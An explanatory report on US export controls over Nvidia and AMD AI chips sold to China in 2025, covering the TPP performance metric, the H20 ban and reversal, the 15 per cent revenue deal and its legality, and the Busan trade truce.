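# Trump–Xi summits and AI chip sales to China, 2025–2026

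## AI chips, export controls and who decides on them

Since April 2025 the United States government has several times changed its rules on which artificial-intelligence (AI) chips American companies may sell to China. Many of the changes came shortly before or after meetings between President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, who met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and then in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen during 2026. Most of the argument has been about chips designed by the American company Nvidia. Its H20 is a weakened chip for the Chinese market, and its H200 is a far stronger chip of the same generation, Hopper. The government has kept the next generation, Blackwell, off the Chinese market throughout. In 2026 the two leaders added AI itself to their agenda. These events bear on whether bargains between leaders can produce limits on AI and whether such commitments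 can last.

### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a processor that does many thousands of multiplications and additions at once, where an ordinary processor does only a few. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and building or using the model consists almost entirely of multiplying those numbers by others and adding up the results.

Companies use accelerators to train AI models and to run them. In training, a developer feeds the model a huge number of examples, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks on thousands of chips. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the product.

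Computing power is also the ingredient of AI that a government can most easily ration. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that can be easily copied, while chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues give four reasons why this makes chips a good point of control in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Outsiders can detect large-scale AI work because it needs big data centres that draw a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips. Officials can count chips and add up their computing power. A handful of companies dominate the crucial steps of production, from design to the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They also acknowledge that better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, that some dangerous systems need little computing power, and that controls give the targeted country strong reason to smuggle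 chips or build its own.

### Measuring a chip

US rules grade a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules and issues licences. Its formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 reflects an industry habit of counting one multiply-and-add step as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets already count that way, so in practice one takes the advertised operations per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the bit length. A chip that can work with several sizes of number gets its highest score. Multiplying by the bit length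 keeps the comparison fair, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. BIS's own example is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its TPP is 2,368 at either bit length.

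The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so by the legal measure it is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20. That TPP is based on 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, because BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips calculations involving zeros. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) lists the rate with sparsity, which is twice as high at 3,958 trillion, and concludes that the H200 has 13 times the H20's computing performance.

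TPP does not include memory. The H200 figures in the lower half of this table come from *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and the H20 figures are again from Wccftech.

| | H20 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second (8-bit, no sparsity) | 296 | 1,979 | 6.7 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

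Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processing units. It matters most for running models. A chatbot generates its answer one word fragment at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each fragment. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the H20 can read all of them at most 57 times a second, and the H200 about 69 times. This limits how fast a single user can get an answer, so the H200 is only about a fifth faster for that user, even though it is nearly seven times as fast at arithmetic. Arithmetic speed starts to matter again when a chip serves many users at once, because one pass through the weights can serve all of them.

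The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank report that warned against large sales, makes the same distinction: processing power usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference. TPP is therefore a decent guide to a chip's usefulness for training models but a poor one for running them. This limitation has come to matter more as models that reason at length or act as agents use more computing power per request.

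The report also notes that buyers wire accelerators together by the thousand, so a larger number of weaker chips can often do the work of stronger ones, at a higher cost. Limiting the quality of chips but not their number therefore still leaves buyers considerable room to add computing power. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and Hopper chips cannot. Even so, the report estimated in December 2025 that for training at 8 bits the H200, a Hopper chip, delivered about 70 per cent of the performance per dollar of the B300, the top Blackwell chip.

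### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The present system dates from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced licence requirements for advanced AI chips and supercomputers bound for China. The Biden administration said that China was using civilian technology to modernise its military, and that advanced chips could train AI that helps design weapons or run surveillance.

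The 2022 rule covered only chips that combined high processing power with a fast link to other chips. These included Nvidia's two leading chips at the time, the A100 and H100. Nvidia slowed the link to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

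BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the link speed and judged chips by TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The density test makes it harder to get round the limit with a larger number of small, efficient chips. For data-centre chips the thresholds work as follows:

- At a TPP of 4,800 or more, the controls apply whatever the density.
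- From 2,400 up to 4,800, they apply if the density is 1.6 or more.
- From 1,600 up to 2,400, they apply only if the density is 3.2 or more.

Within weeks Nvidia had three new chips for China, and the H20 was the strongest of them for large AI systems. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold. In the band below that threshold, a chip's density also had to be under 3.2. Nvidia met this requirement by using the large Hopper chip, which measures about 814 square millimetres, with only 78 of its 144 processing blocks active, giving a density of 2.9 (2,368 divided by 814).

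The thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could leave it high. SemiAnalysis reported at the time that one of the three chips ran language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100, which Nvidia could no longer sell in China. Whether the H20 shows the controls working or failing depends on how the chip is used. Each H20 gave Chinese buyers about a seventh of an H200's performance for training, but came close to matching it for running models. BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, but the H20, which has such memory built in, stayed on sale until the ban of April 2025.

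### How a licence works, and who decides

An export control bars a product from going to a given country or buyer without a government licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress delegated much of that power to the president in this Act. The United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) states that "the President shall control" exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on the president's behalf.

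To sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, Nvidia would need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because the chip's total processing performance (TPP) puts it on BIS's list of controlled goods and China is among the destinations that require a licence. The chips are made in Taiwan, but the controls also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content. Under current regulations, Nvidia's application would have to include a purchase order and state the shipment's combined TPP, here about 158 million. BIS will generally license no more chips than the order specifies.

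The application goes through a review chaired by BIS that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Under a 1995 executive order, a department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to committees of officials, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president.

Reviewers' decisions depend heavily on the licensing policy they apply. Applicants should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, whereas under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits. From 2023, the policy for advanced chips going to China was a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Legally, however, officials could still approve a sale without changing the rules.

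Officials can also change the rules quickly. Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before it takes effect, but the 2018 Act exempts export controls from that requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its 2022 rule before collecting comments. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, took effect on the day of publication. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

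The Act also lets BIS tighten controls less publicly, by notifying a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The government stopped sales of the H20 this way in April 2025. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

Earlier export control laws had expiry dates, which gave Congress a regular occasion to intervene. The 2018 Act has none (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Members who dislike a president's decision must now pass a new law to change it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

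The Act bars the government from charging a fee for a licence and limits the use of controls to a list of purposes. The first is to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms US security. Another is to carry out US foreign policy, which a president can cite when he relaxes a control as part of a diplomatic bargain. Someone would have to challenge that claim in court, and it is not obvious who could. The Congressional Research Service doubts that a chip company would want to sue over the terms of its own licence.

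A president can offer Beijing a licensing decision without first asking Congress. The same discretion lets him or his successor withdraw it later, even after a deal.

### AI diplomacy before 2025

Washington and Beijing had done little on AI itself by the time Trump returned to office. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to open government talks on the risks of advanced AI, and officials from the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, called the attempt "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said the diplomats had not done the groundwork, and the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting could achieve.

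The other result came from Biden and Xi themselves, who affirmed at their November 2024 meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an AI limit, in the broad sense of an agreed restraint on building or using AI, and the first that the two countries had stated together at that level. It required almost no concession from either government. Neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch its missiles, and the statement had no legal force and no means of checking compliance. Neither side publicly offered a tariff cut or a chip licence in exchange.

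### Transactional diplomacy

Under Trump, payment of that kind became normal. In transactional diplomacy, leaders bargain issue by issue and settle the deals personally, and security measures are among the things they exchange. Commentators often use the term loosely. In 2026 PYMNTS, a business news site, applied it to the administration's whole approach to chip licensing. The exchange of security measures separates transactional diplomacy from ordinary trade talks, in which governments bargain over tariffs and purchases and treat military risk separately.

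In 2025 the US lifted a control on chip-design software as part of a small bargain with China. BIS had told the software's makers in May that they needed licences to sell there. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former US officials object to trading national security decisions for commercial concessions or government revenue. They see it as a break with past practice, since Washington used to refuse when Beijing proposed such bargains. Their worry is understandable, because once Washington has traded away one control, Beijing has reason to bargain for the next. The argument for the deal is that American manufacturers needed the magnets and it got shipments moving again.

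## The H20 ban, its reversal and the 15 per cent deal, April to September 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials notified Nvidia privately and published no rule. The requirement became public on 15 April, when Nvidia (2025) disclosed it to investors.

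The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had not covered memory bandwidth or link speed.

Officials cited the security risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Existing rules already restricted the use of American chips in supercomputers above a certain size, even where the chip itself needed no licence. One group quoted in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, wrote that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of those rules, and that DeepSeek had probably broken them too. The group inferred this from the size of the machines, and no court or agency had found a violation. The worry was still reasonable, because a limit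 on how a buyer uses a chip is hard to enforce once the chip is in China.

### What the ban cost

Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. It recorded a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April, about a tenth of that quarter's $44.1 billion revenue (Nvidia, 2025). The company had designed the H20 for China, so it had to write down its stock and account for parts it had promised to buy. H20 sales in the same quarter were $4.6 billion.

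Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the following quarter. It reported in August that it had sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere whom the controls did not restrict, which let it reverse $180 million of the write-down. Total revenue still rose, to $46.7 billion, because demand for Blackwell chips more than made up for the lost H20 sales. The government had put the same requirement on the MI308, a chip made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, which took a charge of about $800 million.

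### Magnets and chips

The ban came during a tariff war in which the United States had raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent and China had answered with 125 per cent. China was also restricting exports of rare-earth magnets, which American factories need for motors and many other products. Negotiators agreed in Geneva in May to lower the tariffs, but each government soon accused the other of breaking the agreement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Chinese were "slow-rolling" the magnets and that Washington then "put on our countermeasures", CNN reported. These included the curb on chip-design software, a halt to some sales of jet-engine parts and a plan to revoke the visas of Chinese students.

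The two sides met again in London in June and agreed on a framework. China would supply rare earths and magnets "up front", according to press accounts summarised in *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States would make concessions in return.

At the time of the London talks, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the administration might ease some chip controls for China but ruled out doing so for the H20, as Wccftech reported, and Lutnick said that the United States would not give China its best chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the deal in a 27 June interview covered by Fortune (2025), speaking of lower tariffs and magnet shipments starting again.

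Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against the ban. Nvidia argued that Chinese developers would build on some company's chips regardless, and that the United States gained if those chips were American. Huang met Trump in July. Within days, on 14 July, Nvidia announced that it was applying to resume H20 sales and that the government had assured it that the licences would be granted.

Lutnick explained the reversal the next day. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he said, as quoted by The Japan Times. NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) reports that he also told CNBC that the Americans had told the Chinese in the magnets deal that sales would restart. On 23 July he said that the United States had offered to lift the H20 controls in exchange for looser restrictions on magnets. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that he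 also attached a condition, saying China could buy the chips "if things are going well".

Lutnick, the commerce secretary in charge of export controls, said three times in nine days that the H20 was part of the exchange. This is good evidence that the administration used the chip as a bargaining item, but weaker evidence of when it did so. Lutnick placed the promise inside the magnets deal, which is hard to reconcile with Hassett's denial. The negotiators may have made an offer in London that Hassett did not know about or did not want to reveal. Or Trump may have decided in July, after seeing Huang, and Lutnick may then have presented the decision as a trade concession because that sounded better than giving in to a company. In either case, Beijing heard from Lutnick that withholding magnets had helped restore H20 sales.

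Trading the H20 control for magnets went further than the trade over design software. According to Lutnick, Washington adopted the May measures as retaliation, so it could lift them once China complied and lose nothing it had wanted to keep. But the government had justified the H20 control in April by the risk that the chips would be used in Chinese supercomputers, and receiving magnets did not reduce that risk.

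### The 15 per cent

Officials began reviewing Nvidia's applications in late July and granted some licences in August. On 10 August, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported for Bloomberg that Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and AMD 15 per cent from MI308 sales, to secure the licences. They cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Trump confirmed the deal the next day and said he had originally asked for 20 per cent, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2025).

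The charge was on revenue, regardless of profit, so Nvidia would owe $15 on every $100 of H20 sales. Its gross margin across all products was about 72 per cent that summer. If the H20 earned the same margin, Nvidia would have kept about $57 of each $100 before overheads and tax, which was much better for the company than no sale.

According to Brady (2025), Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and presented it as a model for other industries. On 27 August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia had by then shipped no H20s under the new licences. She thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if political problems eased. The problems did not ease, partly because Beijing was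 discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chips.

By late February 2026 Nvidia had earned only about $60 million from H20s under the August licences, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. AMD did better, selling about $390 million worth of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that the company was ready to pay the 15 per cent if it shipped the chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025). The first row of this table uses a New York Times estimate from August, which RCR Wireless News' *US government to take 15% cut of AI chip sales to China* repeats.

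| | Sales to China | 15 per cent of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for both companies, per year | about $13.3 billion | $2 billion |
| Nvidia's forecast for one quarter, if politics allowed | $2–5 billion | $300–750 million |
| Nvidia's actual H20 sales under the August licences | about $60 million | $9 million |
| AMD's actual MI308 sales, fourth quarter of 2025 | about $390 million | $58.5 million |

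The government was therefore due at most about $68 million on these sales, and it may have collected nothing. AMD wrote in its annual report of February 2026, after it had started shipping, that there was still no regulation and that "any request" for a share of revenue could lead to litigation. This wording suggests that AMD had not yet paid. By then Trump had moved on to a 25 per cent tariff, which, unlike the revenue share, had a published legal basis.

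### Was it legal?

Lawyers raised two main objections within days. One rests on the Export Clause of the Constitution, which forbids any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court reads this broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the clause bars taxes on exported goods and taxes that directly burden exporting. The Court has struck down a tax on export shipping documents and barred the government from applying marine insurance taxes to export shipments. But it allows general taxes that happen to fall on exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole net income.

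The government may also charge exporters a "user fee" to cover a service it provides. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected a charge on cargo leaving American ports because it looked too much like a tax, although Congress had approved it and called it a user fee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*. Courts ask whether the charge depends on the value of the goods and whether it matches the cost of the service. Suppose Nvidia gets one licence for $1 million of H20s and another for $100 million. It would owe $150,000 on the first and $15 million on the second, though the second application might take officials only somewhat longer to review. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that the payment was clearly not a user fee and that he didn't see what else to call it but a tax.

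This objection has a serious weakness because Nvidia's H20s are made in Taiwan and go to China without passing through the United States, so it is doubtful that they are exported "from any State". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the deal, concedes that this weakens the constitutional case against it. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on the question.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the bigger problem for the administration because it applies whatever route the chips take. It provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. By Trump's own account, he made the licences conditional on payment. The government could argue that the payment was a separate bargain outside the licensing process. Thea Kendler, a former export-control official now at the law firm Mayer Brown, told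 Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the authority for the deal was "murky" even on that reading. The words "in connection with" seem broad enough to cover a side deal made solely to obtain a licence, but no court appears to have interpreted them.

The administration offered little legal argument for the deal. Fortune (2025) reported in mid-August that the Commerce Department was still working out the details. Trump defended the deal as good business, saying that if he was going to let Huang sell the chips, he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something". That remark weakens the legal case for the deal because it presents the 15 per cent as a way to raise money. Only Congress can levy taxes, and it had not authorised this one.

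### Who could have sued

An illegal charge stays in place until someone with the right to sue challenges it. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a ruling could repair. Nvidia and AMD would qualify, but they had little reason to sue because they might lose the licences if they won.

Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that many others would qualify too. Vivian Dong is a lawyer at an advocacy group and wants somebody to bring a case, so her list is probably optimistic. It includes Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which lose sales when Nvidia returns to the market, and American cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers. It also includes AI developers whose Chinese rivals get better hardware, and buyers elsewhere who face higher prices or longer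 waits. Chinese purchasers could object to bearing part of the charge, though Dong thinks they are very unlikely to.

American states are a less obvious candidate. Most of them tax a company on a share of its income:

state tax = tax rate × net income × (sales in the state ÷ sales everywhere)

A payment to Washington lowers Nvidia's net income and therefore its state income tax. If Nvidia paid $100 million, a state with a 9 per cent rate and a tenth of Nvidia's sales would lose $900,000. The sum is small, but the Supreme Court has accepted a direct loss of specific tax revenue as an injury for standing to sue.

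The argument has a gap when applied to the competitors. The licences hurt them, so they would have to show that the government granted the licences because of the payment. Dong relies on Trump's statements for this. But Nvidia said in July, weeks before anyone reported a payment, that the government had promised it the licences, and Lutnick said they were in return for magnets. The government's lawyers could quote both statements as evidence that it would have granted the licences anyway. States and customers are in a better position because the charge itself costs them money.

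All of them would also have needed an actual charge to challenge in court, and in 2025 there was only an "expectation". The Cato Institute predicted early on that the deal might avoid court review for some time, even though it was probably unconstitutional. This seems right, because the administration never wrote the requirement down, which made it harder both to collect the money and to challenge the demand.

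### A price on a security control

Many critics cared less about the tax question than about what the government was selling. A former export-control official said the payments smelled of "bribery or blackmail, or both", according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). A letter of 11 September published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025), a California Democrat, called the payments unlawful and warned that charging companies to export set a dangerous precedent for national security. Critics beyond the left included Cato, which usually favours freer trade and discussed the deal under the heading of crony capitalism.

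The objection is strong. If H20s in China would help the Chinese military, a payment to the US Treasury does not reduce the danger. If they would not, the government had no good reason to stop the sales. Taking a percentage of revenue also gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales, when it is responsible for deciding which sales are too risky.

The administration answered that the H20 no longer mattered much. Trump called it "obsolete". Lutnick said in an interview quoted in Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, and that he wanted the Chinese to keep using American technology. He also said that Huawei's best chip was now comparable. If so, keeping the ban would mostly have moved sales from Nvidia to Huawei and helped Huawei improve, which is the best argument for lifting it.

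The H20 was as capable in July as it had been in April. Lutnick himself recalled that the administration had looked at it on taking office and found it "pretty powerful". Nvidia began shipping an improved Blackwell model in between, which may have lowered the H20's rank among Nvidia's chips, but that rank is a poor measure of what a buyer can do with it. The H20 still came close to the H200 for running models, and it had willing buyers, including a customer outside China that was under no restriction and took $650 million worth that summer.

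## The Busan truce of October 2025

The calm that followed the summer's deals ended on 29 September 2025, when BIS widened its main trade blacklist, the Entity List. BIS lists an organisation when it has specific grounds to believe that the organisation threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers then need extra licences to sell it goods covered by US export rules, and BIS usually refuses to grant them.

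Before the change, a listed company could set up a legally separate subsidiary and buy American goods through it until BIS listed the subsidiary too. The affiliates rule, set out in BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed firms together held at least 50 per cent. A company owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 25 per cent by another was therefore covered. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers, and were liable even if they did not know that a customer was covered.

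The rule covered about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025). It had little effect on sales of the strongest AI chips in China, because those chips needed a licence whoever the buyer was. It mattered more for the many less sensitive goods that an unlisted subsidiary could otherwise buy freely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in its *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that loopholes had for too long allowed exports that undermined national security.

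### China's controls of 9 October

Ten days later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued six notices restricting exports of rare earths, battery goods and superhard materials, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *China tightens export controls on rare earths*. The most far-reaching, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to get a Chinese permit before exporting certain magnets, magnet parts and chipmaking materials made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the item's value. A German firm selling a $200 magnet assembly to an American factory would need a Chinese permit if the assembly contained 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, one of the listed metals.

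Under the notice, MOFCOM would in principle refuse permits for foreign military users, companies on China's own control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would decide case by case on items for making advanced chips and on items for AI research with potential military uses. Processors counted as advanced at 14 nanometres or smaller, which includes the H20, the H200 and Blackwell.

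The law firm Jones Day (2025) noted that China had never before applied controls of this kind to foreign-made rare earth goods, and that it had modelled them on US rules covering foreign goods with American content or technology. The Chinese controls also included a 50 per cent rule.

Trump said the controls had come "out of the blue", but Sun Yun, a China specialist at the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, told the Associated Press that Beijing was reacting, disproportionately, to US sanctions on Chinese companies that week and to new port fees on Chinese ships. The affiliates rule was probably part of the reason too, since China copied its ownership test and later traded one measure for the other. But Beijing may well have prepared the six detailed notices in advance for the next American move, since ten days is a short time to draft them.

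### Why Washington gave up an export control

Trump replied on 10 October by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November and export controls on "any and all critical software". He also said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi in South Korea at the end of the month, but he did not cancel the meeting. American share prices had their worst day since April, according to the Associated Press' *Trump threatens tech export limits, new 100% tariff on Chinese imports* (2025).

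China's leverage came from its hold on supply. Gracelin Baskaran, a minerals expert at CSIS, told the Associated Press that China mined 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and made 93 per cent of its permanent magnets. American manufacturers and arms makers could not replace those magnets quickly. The 0.1 per cent rule, due to start on 1 December, also covered magnets made in other countries from Chinese metal.

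The United States could hurt China by cutting off software and other technology and by taxing its exports. Adding 100 per cent to the existing 30 per cent tariff would have halted much of the trade between the two countries, according to the administration's own earlier statements. But a tariff that high would also have raised prices for Americans, and investors had already reacted badly to the prospect. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another think tank, called the situation "mutually assured disruption".

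Both governments therefore had good reason to settle. If Washington had only dropped its tariff threat, Beijing would have been back where it was in early October, with the affiliates rule still in force. Beijing wanted the rule gone, and Washington could give it up fairly easily because it was only a month old and a temporary licence still allowed some of the affected trade until 28 November. China could shelve its controls on foreign-made goods before they took effect. On these two items, the deal returned both sides roughly to their mid-September positions.

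The truce reopened an old loophole in US export controls. BIS had written in September that listed companies could evade the restrictions by creating new firms, and nothing in the agreement with China made that harder. The truce was also the third time since July that Washington had relaxed an export control in return for rare earths, after chip-design software and, if Lutnick's account is correct, the H20.

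### The terms of 30 October

MOFCOM had announced that Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead a delegation to talks in Malaysia from 24 to 27 October. The negotiators settled most of the terms there, and Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October. The main American account is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), dated 1 November. MOFCOM published a shorter Chinese statement. The table combines the two and takes the end dates of China's suspensions from later announcements.

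| Commitment | By | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the affiliates rule | US | 9 November 2026 |
| Keep a 24 per cent tariff suspended | US | 10 November 2026 |
| Suspend port fees and other shipping measures | US | November 2026 |
| Cut the tariff imposed over fentanyl from 20 to 10 per cent | US | no date |
| Suspend the controls of 9 October | China | 10 November 2026 |
| Suspend a 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | China | 27 November 2026 |
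| Buy at least 12 million tonnes of US soybeans | China | end of 2025 |
| Buy at least 25 million tonnes of US soybeans a year | China | end of 2028 |
| End investigations of US companies in the chip supply chain | China | no date |

The date for gallium and the other minerals comes from Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025). The two governments have since extended the suspensions of the affiliates rule and the October controls to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

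The soybean purchases run two years longer than the suspensions. If the truce had lapsed in November 2026, China would still have owed 50 million tonnes of soybeans for 2027 and 2028, according to the White House, but would have had little reason to buy them.

Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the suspension of the affiliates rule in a television interview on the day of the meeting. The law firm ArentFox Schiff remarked that the news had not come from BIS, the agency that wrote the rule. BIS then published *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), which gave no reason for the suspension and did not mention China. In it, BIS estimated that exporters would file 245 fewer licence applications over the year. That number is small compared with 20,000 firms, probably because a supplier that expects a refusal drops the customer instead of applying.

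BIS suspended the affiliates rule by removing it from the regulations on 10 November 2025 and scheduling it to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted first. This let Washington keep the threat of restrictions without announcing a new control, and it gave Beijing a reason to keep its side of the deal for the year. The two governments would also soon have to bargain over the rule again. Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025) reported that they would continue discussing what should follow the suspension.

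### Two accounts of one deal

The two governments described the rare-earth terms differently. According to a White House fact sheet, China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. China would also issue general licences for American users and their suppliers, which the White House called the de facto removal of controls imposed since 2023. MOFCOM promised only to suspend the measures of 9 October for one year and to "study and refine specific plans". It did not mention general licences or the rare-earth controls China had introduced in April.

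China's actions were closer to its own statement. It suspended the 2024 ban on selling gallium and similar materials to American buyers, so an American carmaker, for example, could hope for easier supplies. But the law firm GvW (2025) explained that a separate clause of the 2024 announcement, which bars exports of any dual-use goods to the US military, stayed in force.

MOFCOM's statement also presents the suspensions of the affiliates rule and the October controls as an exchange. The White House fact sheet puts them in separate lists of Chinese and American actions, so someone who read only the fact sheet would not learn that the administration had traded a security control for rare earths. Only the White House gave soybean figures, while MOFCOM spoke of "expanding agricultural product trade". MOFCOM also said that China would "properly resolve" issues over the video app TikTok, which the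 White House did not mention.

Neither government announced any commitment on AI. The fact sheet has nothing on AI, and its only terms on chips concern China's treatment of American chip companies and supplies of older chips from the manufacturer Nexperia. Xi did suggest working together on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025) lists it, alongside telecom fraud and infectious diseases, among areas with "good potential" for cooperation.

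### Why Blackwell stayed out

Trump had hinted in August that he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell chip. On 29 October, while flying to South Korea, he called Blackwell the "super-duper chip" and said he would speak to Xi about it, Business Recorder reported. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips but were "not talking about the Blackwell". Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that Blackwell had not come up and that the talks had focused on China's rare-earth controls.

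Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025), in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China*, explain the change, citing unnamed current and former officials. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had asked Trump to allow Blackwell sales, and Trump wanted to raise this with Xi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials told Trump that the sales would strengthen China's AI data centres and threaten national security. Greer and Lutnick, who helped lead the trade talks, also opposed them. Faced with almost united opposition, Trump dropped the subject.

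The account is believable, although officials who had won an argument with Huang had some interest in telling it that way. Lutnick's part in it fits his remark in July that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. It also helped the opponents that they were not asking Trump to give up very much. The United States was already preparing other concessions in exchange for magnets, so he could get his deal without Blackwell.

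It is unclear how much Beijing would have given up to get Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Two people familiar with the Chinese market doubted that Beijing would soon change its stance on Nvidia's chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). They said China did not want to settle for inferior chips like the H20, which suggests it might have valued Blackwell more.

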